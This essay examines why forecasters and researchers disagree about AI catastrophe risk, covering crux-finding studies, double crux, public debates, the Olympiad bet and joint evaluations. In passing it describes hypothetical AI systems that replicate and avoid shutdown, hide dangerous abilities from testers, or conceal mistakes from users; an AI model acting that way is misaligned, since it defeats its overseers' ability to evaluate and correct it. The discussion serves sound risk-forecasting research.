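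Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that something important had happened, rather than just planning to follow their friends. If so, the answers fit the agreement theorems. But these cruxes are rather uninformative, because a sceptic who would follow the superforecasters hasn't said what evidence would persuade the superforecasters. As with Ada and Ben's institute, the different levels of trust don't show that either group is behaving irrationally, but they make it harder for information to pass between the groups.

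Apart from this, the two groups' top five questions had little in common, so evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not resolve the other's. The concerned group's questions were mostly about alignment, although one about war between major powers ranked second. The sceptics cared more about whether lethal technology was advancing, whether AI had swung an election without anyone directing it to, and whether developers had shut down an expensive system because it sought power.

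Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, meaning that the answers would not change the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe. One was whether US growth would average 4%. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some noted that the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Another was whether the government would require testing. This result is more surprising, because the groups disagreed sharply about whether it would happen, with the median concerned participant giving it an 80% chance and the median sceptic 10%.

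These rankings come from very few people. The organisers tested how stable the rankings were by repeatedly drawing random samples from the participants. The concerned group's top questions mostly kept their places. The sceptics' first choice ranked above each of the other questions in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was noise. Values were higher when the organisers picked the best question for each person separately, with a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. But choosing the best of 37 hasty answers for each person tends to exaggerate that question's value.

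### When an answer brings two people together

The answer to a question can inform two people and still leave them further apart. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer is expected to narrow or widen their disagreement.

 To measure how far apart two estimates a and b are, Rosenberg and colleagues add D(a, b), which is what a person at b would gain by switching to a if a is right, to D(b, a), the same gain with the roles reversed. The sum simplifies to

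disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it combines the two scales on which the earlier cases gave such different pictures. VOD compares the disagreement now with the average disagreement after the answer:

VOD = disagreement now − [P × disagreement if yes + (1 − P) × disagreement if no]

P is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. They should expect to agree more if the VOD is positive and less if it is negative.

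In the worked example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether it does or not. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He would put doom at 60% if it arrived and 0.4% if it didn't, so his overall estimate is 1%. Their current disagreement, using base-10 logarithms, is 0.59 × 2.17, or 1.28. The disagreement falls to 0 if AGI arrives and rises to about 1.53 if it doesn't. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 have a geometric mean of 1, so the compromise probability is 50% and the expected disagreement is about 0.77. The VOD is therefore about 0.52.

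Neither Alice nor Bob believes that compromise. Alice expects the disagreement to vanish, and Bob expects it to grow slightly. The formula also implies that VOD can never be positive when two people give a crux the same probability. Each person's average future estimate equals their present one, so if they give the two answers the same weights, the gap between their averages doesn't change. A good shared crux must therefore be something whose probability they already dispute, and VOD measures the part of a disagreement about catastrophe that depends on different expectations for the nearer future.

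### The best shared crux

The most successful question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 had one of the two versions of this question as their best shared crux. The next most successful question was best for seven pairs.

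The median pair, identified by aliases, are Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, for a compromise of 22%. If it happened, Blake would rise only to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, leaving them about 30 points apart. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.5, which they calculate by applying the 5.35% fall in their logarithmic measure to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, and the log-odds gap would fall from 5.0 to 4.9. By any of these measures, the best question they found leaves roughly 95% or more of the disagreement in place.

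Most of the expected narrowing of the gap between the two sides comes from the concerned participants becoming less worried if several more years pass without such a finding. Some sceptics would become much more worried if it did happen, but they considered it so unlikely that this adds little to the expected narrowing.

Other questions would probably push people apart. The one that would do so most was the concerned group's favourite, about whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. In the median pair for that question, the concerned participant's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if this happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't, while the sceptic's would stay at one in a billion. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the most likely result was a wider gap.

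Better questions may exist, and the organisers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once. Three of these events together might change minds far more than any one of them. Still, the participants had good reason to look for strong cruxes, and the small VOD figures suggest that different expectations for 2030 explain only a little of their disagreement about 2100.

### What people picture behind a "yes"

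In a comment on a draft, Alex Lawsen pointed out that people's expectations can affect how they understand a question. For example, if people are asked what they would conclude if an AI resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI might picture a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't might picture a trivial case that only technically counts. Their answers would seem to show that they interpret the same evidence differently, even though they might respond identically to either event if they saw it.

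The METR question seems to have had this problem. Blake gave it a fairly high chance for a sceptic, reasoning that evaluators might pressure a model into meeting the criteria. Blake would have given a far lower figure for a model doing these things unprompted. Another sceptic, Kim, pictured a self-copying AI that nobody could hunt down. Kim gave this only a 0.1% chance, but it would have raised Kim's estimate of AI danger from 0.02% to 5%. Ume, a concerned participant, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a capable and hostile system would hide such abilities from its testers, so one that displayed them was probably aligned.

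Participants were split even more evenly on what very fast economic growth would mean. Ten would be more worried if world output grew by over 15% in a single year before 2070, eight would be less worried and four would not change their estimates. The concerned group was also divided. Vincent would put the risk at 60% with such growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI probably have much in common. Stella would put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella took a yes to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Their answers imply likelihood ratios of about 3.5 for Vincent and 1/11 for Stella. Vincent's explanation doesn't mention the exclusion, so discussing it might remove part of their disagreement.

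People may also not know very well what would change their minds. The conditional forecasts were unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public were paying more attention.

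### Agreement about the longer run

The groups looked much closer when the organisers asked about later dates and a wider range of harms. Both expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The term meant AI that outperforms humans at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. So the dispute can't be explained simply by the sceptics doubting that AI will become very capable this century.

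The two groups did disagree about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023, was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Some sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones. The sceptics also thought it more likely that people would develop powerful AI and then not use it widely, with a median of 20% against the concerned group's 4%. These dates are hard to interpret, though. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, asked whether displacement included people choosing to rely on trustworthy AI advisers or gradually merging with AI. The organisers agreed that the wording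 was ambiguous and could cover good outcomes.

Another set of questions covered severe harm from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction in the median country falling below 4 out of 10.

| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
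| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives the figures that Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The groups' final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 5.3 apart in log-odds. For this broader set of harms, the gap is 1.9 by 2100 and 0.4 over a thousand years. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from including milder harms, and the rest from the longer period. In percentage points, however, including milder harms widens the gap between the forecasts for 2100, from about 20 to 27.

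Despite this agreement, the two groups may also disagree about which harms will occur. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median probability of 12% to AI deliberately causing extinction, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%. The sceptics gave slightly higher probabilities than the concerned group to misery without extinction, such as people using AI to run a worldwide surveillance state. The organisers didn't ask for the same breakdown after 2100. A sceptic's 30% and a concerned participant's 40% could therefore refer to different futures, and preventing the sceptic's might require better politics more than better alignment research.

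### Slow change or the fate of other species

Many of the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take years to spread, people adapt, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants were more likely to start from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans spread across the world, so on this view humanity's prospects look poor once AI is much more capable than we are. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would soon die out, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something much smarter.

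80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a 2024 summary of an interview with Karger, adds that sceptics see the world as more resilient and that the groups disagree about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI. The tournament's forecasts for other risks were consistent with this.

A call between Blake and a concerned participant, Wesley, shows how such beliefs produce very different estimates. Blake argued that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that a car would crash within one particular tenth of a mile. Blake also argued that the world is complicated and that people differ in their politics, biology and reactions to threats, which makes it harder to kill everyone quickly. When Wesley asked about safeguards, Blake conceded that present ones looked insufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how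 that fitted with Blake's estimate of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning much of the probability to possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why complexity should save anyone, since most of the unpredicted possibilities need not be good for humans, just as most random arrangements of atoms contain no humans. The moderator concluded that the two disagreed about whether things turn out well by default.

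I find Wesley's objection strong but incomplete. Unknown possibilities don't automatically favour survival, but Blake could reply that humanity, unlike random arrangements of atoms, has survived many events nobody predicted. They disagree about how much weight that record deserves when the threat is a new kind of intelligence.

The groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics often wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, while concerned participants were readier to act on reasoning about what AI systems would do. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as part of a broader difference in worldview. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this was premature, because if the concerned participants trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached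 to. Another suggested, more charitably, that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs an argument for why it will come, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same people about a different dispute, preferably one in which the sceptics are the ones predicting something unprecedented.

### Priors, models or unshared knowledge

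The two sides give the same crux different likelihood ratios, which they would not do if they had the same model of AI and differed only in their priors. Kim's answers to the METR question imply that an evaluator would report the three abilities in about 25% of worlds heading for catastrophe and 0.1% of the others, a ratio of about 260. Yael's imply 42% and 28%, a ratio of 1.5. Kim would see such abilities as a surprising and strong sign of danger, while Yael expects to see them fairly often even if everything turns out well. Some of this gap may come from picturing different events, as Lawsen suggested, but it seems to come mainly from different models.

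The beliefs about slow change and about other species are closer to priors, since people held them before considering any particular evidence about AI, but facts can still affect them. One concerned participant had already lowered their estimate because of the record of past extinctions, and a sceptic could check how quickly past technologies spread.

Unshared knowledge is the hardest to assess. Blake admitted not knowing enough technical detail to judge the safeguards, and several sceptics held views about how AI systems learn that a specialist might have corrected or confirmed. But Blake already suspected that the safeguards would be inadequate and still gave a probability of about one in a thousand. More technical knowledge would have changed that estimate only if it had also changed Blake's view of what happens when safeguards fail.

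## Double crux and public dialogues between opponents

In the 2023 study, participants mostly worked out on their own what would change their minds. In double crux, two opponents do this together. They may find the question that divides them, bring their estimates closer, or agree on what to do even though their estimates are as far apart as before. They can easily achieve one of these without the others.

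### The procedure

*Double crux* (Sabien 2017) describes the method for people who had not attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), where Sabien taught. The two people look for a shared crux that they also disagree about, ideally one that is more concrete and easier to check than the original dispute.

CFAR's instructions have five steps. In this example, Ada and Ben work at an AI company.

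1. Find a disagreement. Ada wants to delay the company's new model, and Ben wants to release it. (A difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%, would also do.)
2. Make it specific, preferably by choosing between actions. They settle on whether to release the model on Monday or give outside testers another month.
3. Look for cruxes separately, then compare lists. Ada expects the testers to find dangerous behaviour that the company's own tests missed. Ben expects them to find nothing new.
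4. Imagine the crux settled each way. Ada pictures the testers finding nothing and notices that she would be happy to release. Ben pictures them catching the model hiding its mistakes from users, and he would want to wait.
5. Repeat. They ask why they expect different results from the testers, and keep going until they reach something they can look up or test.

Ada and Ben could now ask the testers to spend a few days on an early version. If Ada and Ben were instead arguing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, the fourth step would probably fail. Good test results might lower Ada's estimate from 30% to 25%, and bad ones might raise Ben's from 1% to 2%, so neither would switch sides.

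The method also depends on the people using it. Sabien asks them for a willingness to be wrong, good faith, curiosity, and confidence that the question has a true answer. He counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone knows whether it is true, because both people now agree that their disagreement depends on it. He also thought the method had great potential for complicated subjects such as existential risk.

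### Evidence that it changes minds

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether double crux changes people's beliefs. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the CFAR handbook's version of the method, is labeled "Preliminary/tentative".

The most detailed figures come from a questionnaire that 124 people filled in at CFAR workshops. They had paired off, chosen something they disagreed about and tried the method for about 20 minutes, with staff available to help. Forty-nine percent said they had found a double crux, and they rated the value of their conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.6 among the rest. The questionnaire had no question about whether anyone's belief had changed, so it gives some evidence that people can quickly locate a disagreement when they pick the topic themselves, but no evidence that they reduce it.

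CFAR came closer to an experiment at one workshop, where two instructors taught double crux to half the group while Sabien taught the other half how honest discussions go wrong. He reported that the double-crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but he gave no figures. He also noted that only the double-crux group had learned to turn a dispute into specific predictions, and that skill, rather than the search for cruxes, might explain the difference.

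Eli Tyre, who was developing the class, said he had seen the method resolve disagreements completely, mostly between CFAR staff who knew it well. In one of his examples, the method helped two people arguing about open borders find an information gap. They disagreed about how many more people would immigrate, and settled it with published statistics and a rough calculation.

### Beliefs with many small supports

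Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objected that the shared crux the method is meant to find rarely exists. A thoughtful person's view of a hard subject usually rests on many considerations of modest weight, so refuting the most important one may lower their confidence without changing their mind. It is even rarer for two people's views to depend on the same consideration. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good research. He expected to change his mind if he lost, but he thought Shulman could lose and still have other reasons to think well of MIRI.

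Lewis also proposed a test of whether people's supposed cruxes are real. If someone would give up a claim on learning that its crux was false, they can't be more confident of the claim than of the crux. A person who is 90% sure of a claim and 60% sure of its crux must have other reasons for the claim. This rule is a little too strict, because it assumes that the claim would be impossible without the crux. If the person would still be 50% sure of the claim after learning that the crux was false, they could consistently be up to 80% sure of it now (60% × 1 + 40% × 0.5), but not 90%. Lewis offered odds of 5 to 1 that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break his rule. Nobody in the discussion ran the test.

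He also worried that the method could do harm. If two people agree that everything depends on one consideration, they may both be giving it too much weight, and settling it could make them more confident in a shared mistake. He preferred what he had seen skilled philosophers do. Each person names the considerations that most affect their view, and the two discuss them roughly in order of how much each could change either person's estimate, leaving a topic once it stops being productive.

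Sabien replied that most people's beliefs are less balanced than Lewis supposed. He said they often rest on one reason, and people add others later because a long list looks more convincing. He also saw the method partly as training that could give beginners in an afternoon some of the habits that philosophers take years to acquire. Another CFAR staff member said that a typical belief has many cruxes, which Lewis took as a sign that CFAR had no settled account of how its method worked.

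Tyre accepted much of the criticism but thought that many separate reasons can depend on one hidden assumption. For example, someone may believe that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and trust in physics, but all of these reasons become irrelevant if the person turns out to be on the Moon. He thought the method worked best when two people with similar goals had to decide what to do.

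Disputes about the probability of an AI catastrophe are far from resting on a single shared crux. Garfinkel and Lifland's disagreement covered all six of Carlsmith's premises, and resolving the best shared crux in the 2023 study was expected to reduce the median pair's disagreement by only about 5%. Lewis therefore seems to be right about this subject, although people deciding whether to release a particular model may well have a double crux.

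### Ngo and Yudkowsky look for a crux

Between September and November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky debated several less pessimistic researchers in a private chatroom, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. The debaters knew the vocabulary of double crux and explicitly searched for cruxes, though they didn't follow CFAR's five steps. The logs are therefore a useful record of what happens when well-informed people look for cruxes in their disagreements about AI risk.

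Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, began by offering one reason for optimism, that AI systems would eventually do most of the work of aligning their successors. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and would by then be extremely dangerous. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him. They then discussed whether people could build an AI that understood the world much better than humans do but was much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky said he would have to revise his model of intelligence if someone showed him that the problems he had in mind could be solved without searching for actions that lead to a desired result.

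Ngo and Yudkowsky had done well by CFAR's standard, because they disagreed about whether great intelligence comes with the pursuit of goals, and the question mattered to both of them. But they had no agreed way to answer it, and the best evidence available in 2021 did not help because they gave it different likelihood ratios. That evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do various reasoning tasks without seeming to pursue goals. Ngo took this as some evidence that high intelligence does not have to come with the pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 worked mostly by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns, and that its lack of goals was connected with its lack of deeper problem-solving ability.

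Yudkowsky also had arguments he could not or would not share. He told Ngo that proving theorems and manipulating people have more in common than they appear to, but that he had had little success explaining why. In comments on *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he added that he would not list the abilities current systems lacked, because a correct list would help people build dangerous AI. If the arguments were good, part of the disagreement was an information gap that no conversation could close while they went unshared. Ngo had no way to check whether they were good, and asked how the two might proceed.

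Future evidence did not look much more likely to settle the disagreement. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science well before it became uncontrollable. Yudkowsky answered that his view allowed for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not for an AI that could design molecular machinery. So even spectacular results in mathematics would not favor either view, and the results that would might come only when the danger was already close.

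A few views did change, and in one clear case Yudkowsky revised a belief because of a fact Shulman supplied. Yudkowsky had argued that stopping other countries from building advanced AI would need cooperation on the scale of the Second World War. Shulman pointed out that the whole world's supply of advanced chips depended on a single chain of suppliers, including one maker of the machines that print them, the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky said he had "updated somewhat", and that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough. They then agreed that the world could probably not replace ASML in two years but could in ten.

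Ngo moved the other way on governance. He had expected governments to put at least as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into fighting COVID. On reflection, he wrote that the measures he had proposed would take too much effort to justify his level of optimism. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to GPT-3, and Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a view close to Paul Christiano's. But Ngo mentioned that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before OpenAI released its GPT models, so those models had apparently widened their disagreement more than weeks of conversation narrowed it.

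### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky found so little to bet on

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would arrive. Christiano expected a soft takeoff, in which companies steadily scale up roughly the technology they already have and its effects grow fairly predictably over decades. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which someone discovers how to build general AI, surprises the world, and soon has a system powerful enough to save or destroy it. A soft takeoff would give people more warning and more chances to correct mistakes.

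These views sound like they should produce very different forecasts, and the two men spent a good deal of time looking for some. They found almost none that would be settled in time, partly because Yudkowsky made few confident predictions about the intervening years. He considered the future hard to predict, and said he struggled to think of non-obvious claims he was over 75% sure of.

Yudkowsky could name events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or a company spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was near. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until after humanity had faced the alignment problem, so that prediction didn't test his view. He thought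 events seldom refute a worldview and more often weaken it a little.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also could not always agree on which of their views a new result supported. In their last conversation, they discussed EfficientZero, a program reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. But he admitted he was having trouble working out how many frames an earlier system, MuZero, would have needed, and without that baseline nobody could say how large the improvement was.

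The participants offered their own explanations in a public discussion afterwards, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). Christiano said that he thought in terms of a broad spread of possible futures, and that Yudkowsky believed in strong regularities that hold in all of them. On this account, when someone described a hopeful future, Yudkowsky would judge it implausible because he noticed it broke one of these regularities. The other person would find it no less plausible than any other detailed story about the future, each of which is unlikely.

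Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher who took part, was puzzled by the demand that people describe the single future they expect, since a good reasoner considers many hypotheses. Nate Soares replied that people who do this can easily combine incompatible features. He asked Shah to describe at least one hopeful world in full detail, to show that it was consistent.

Ngo concluded in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that differing attitudes to high-level abstractions had held back the debate about AI itself, and that further argument would probably meet the same obstacle. He recommended that people try to think from within Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive his conclusions, and then look for clearer cruxes. If Ngo was right, the remaining disagreement came largely from differences in interpretation. This is somewhat uncertain, because Ngo was only one participant and Yudkowsky had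 arguments he had not shared.

### The Olympiad bet

The one clean near-term disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky found concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, defined the question as whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which he got by doubling the forecast on the site Metaculus, and Christiano later treated that answer as exactly 16%.

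Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

The two men staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally would have a reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't, the observer should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% divided by 84%). A commenter thought doubling was far too strong a response to one question that neither man had thought very hard about. Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less.

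More unusually, Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. The figures in the last column of the table are inferred from the ones he gave, using the rule that a present estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones.

| Christiano's belief | Before | If an AI won gold | If none did (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
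| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

The revisions imply likelihood ratios of 2 for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and about 2.3 for hard takeoff. Both are close to the factor of 2 by which a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's reliability. Christiano called the figures rough and warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with whether AI progress is smooth in areas where companies invest heavily. He wrote that many other questions did bear on that, but he and Yudkowsky had been unable to find one on which they disagreed.

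In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both achieved gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad, but the wording of the bet caused some confusion. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas the formal terms required an AI built before that summer's contest. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market page, includes Christiano's attempt to clear this up. The market eventually resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

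So Yudkowsky won the bet. The discussion under it doesn't show whether Christiano made the changes he had announced. He had said he would make smaller ones if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. An AI won gold only in the last of the four years. Neither man said in advance how the result would affect his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A higher chance of hard takeoff ought to make Christiano somewhat more worried, but there is no figure for how much. When the result came in, one reader remarked that he had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement.

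We would have learned more from a wider range of bets. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and their estimates differed by only 0.8 in log-odds, but they disagreed strongly about the larger question of how AI would arrive.

### Common ground in 2025

Two widely read and sharply opposed accounts of the future of AI appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up greatly. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its authors, had earlier put the risk described in Carlsmith's report at 65% and 30% respectively. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

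That November, both sides signed a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that matches the best humans at virtually everything people do, but works faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
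|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Life would not be normal if it arrived within ten years, but it will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether it is likely within ten years, and whether a laboratory could build it without long experience in the real world |
| Tests of AI ability | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether developers will probably fix this within ten years or take much longer |
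| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI if alignment failed |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would bring explosive progress or run into real-world limits |

The two sides also agreed on policy. They wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test systems during and after training. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they thought current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. People can support all of this whether they expect strong AGI in 2030 or not for fifty years, because it would be useful either way and has comparatively few drawbacks. The list does not include slowing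 AI development, where their forecasts would presumably matter much more.

The statement seems to record existing agreement rather than changed beliefs. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, another of the *AI 2027* authors, and Nicholas Carlini, who later wrote the statement's first draft. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Each side had apparently misjudged what the other expected. At the workshop they learned more about their opponents' views, but their own views of AI stayed much the same.

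The statement reports revised forecasts only from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Since April, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. This brought them closer to Kapoor and Narayanan, but they attributed the changes to recent events and improvements to their forecasting model, and did not mention their opponents' arguments.

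Some of the agreement is also weaker than it looks. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it an 80% chance can both call it "possible". Kokotajlo, with a median of 2030, could only just agree that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The points about strong AGI are mostly conditional. Both sides accept that it would transform the world if it came soon, but they still disagree about whether it will.

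The statement does help locate the dispute. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside obstacles to hold it back. Kapoor and Narayanan had written that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI systems improved themselves in this way. This is about as close to a double crux as any of these public exchanges has come. It still needs a test that can give a result before AI automates AI research, because the two sides otherwise expect much the same from the next few years. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and the statement contains no answer. Its authors said they were working together on measurements that could tell the two futures apart early.

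### Joint tests in 2026

The closest thing to such measurements so far is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). CRUX gives AI agents a few long, messy real-world tasks, and researchers then read the records of what the agents did. This addresses the dispute about test scores, because a company can train a model on any task precise enough to be marked automatically.

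In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues report that it made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved it.

The second study, in July 2026, came closer to the central dispute. Agents attempted AI research, and the researchers whose work they were trying to match rejected the resulting papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes the method as a test of companies' claims that their AI can improve itself, and mentions that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the agents started.

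Recording predictions in advance makes it much harder for people to decide afterwards that they had expected a result. The 17 researchers who launched CRUX hold a range of views about the future of AI, but none of the *AI 2027* authors is among them, so it is not yet a joint project of the two camps. CRUX would test their disagreement much better if those authors recorded predictions for the same experiments, and if everyone also wrote down, as Christiano did for the Olympiad, how each result would change their longer-run expectations.

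## Do people who know less change their minds when given the arguments?

Most of the people in the cases so far knew the main arguments before anyone tried to change their minds. If unequal information explains much of the disagreement about AI, people who have never come across those arguments should change their estimates the most when they hear them, and they should end up near people who have known the same arguments for years. Where they end up matters because a persuasive speaker can move an uninformed audience in either direction.

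### What AI researchers know about the case for worry

Someone can be an expert on AI and still know little about the arguments that it is dangerous. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had worked in machine learning or published research on it. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He reached most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

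Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

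In Field's survey, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract describes them as the share who had heard of it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence means. 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, so gaps in vocabulary are normal even among specialists.

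People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field nonetheless calls the link between familiarity and concern strong. He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, much as one sceptic in the 2022 tournament had complained.

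### Worried people read more about the subject

Knowledge and worry could be correlated even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI from the start. Half of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others then read up on the subject, and nobody changes their mind. Now 100 of the 180 well-informed researchers are worried (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 who know little (12%). In a survey, the informed researchers would be more than four times as likely to worry, and readers could easily conclude that the information had made them worry.

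This problem is called self-selection, and it can also arise when people stop reading. A researcher who finds the first article unconvincing may never reach terms like "scalable oversight", so her scepticism would explain her unfamiliarity rather than the other way round. Temperament or friends could also lead someone both to worry about AI and to read about it.

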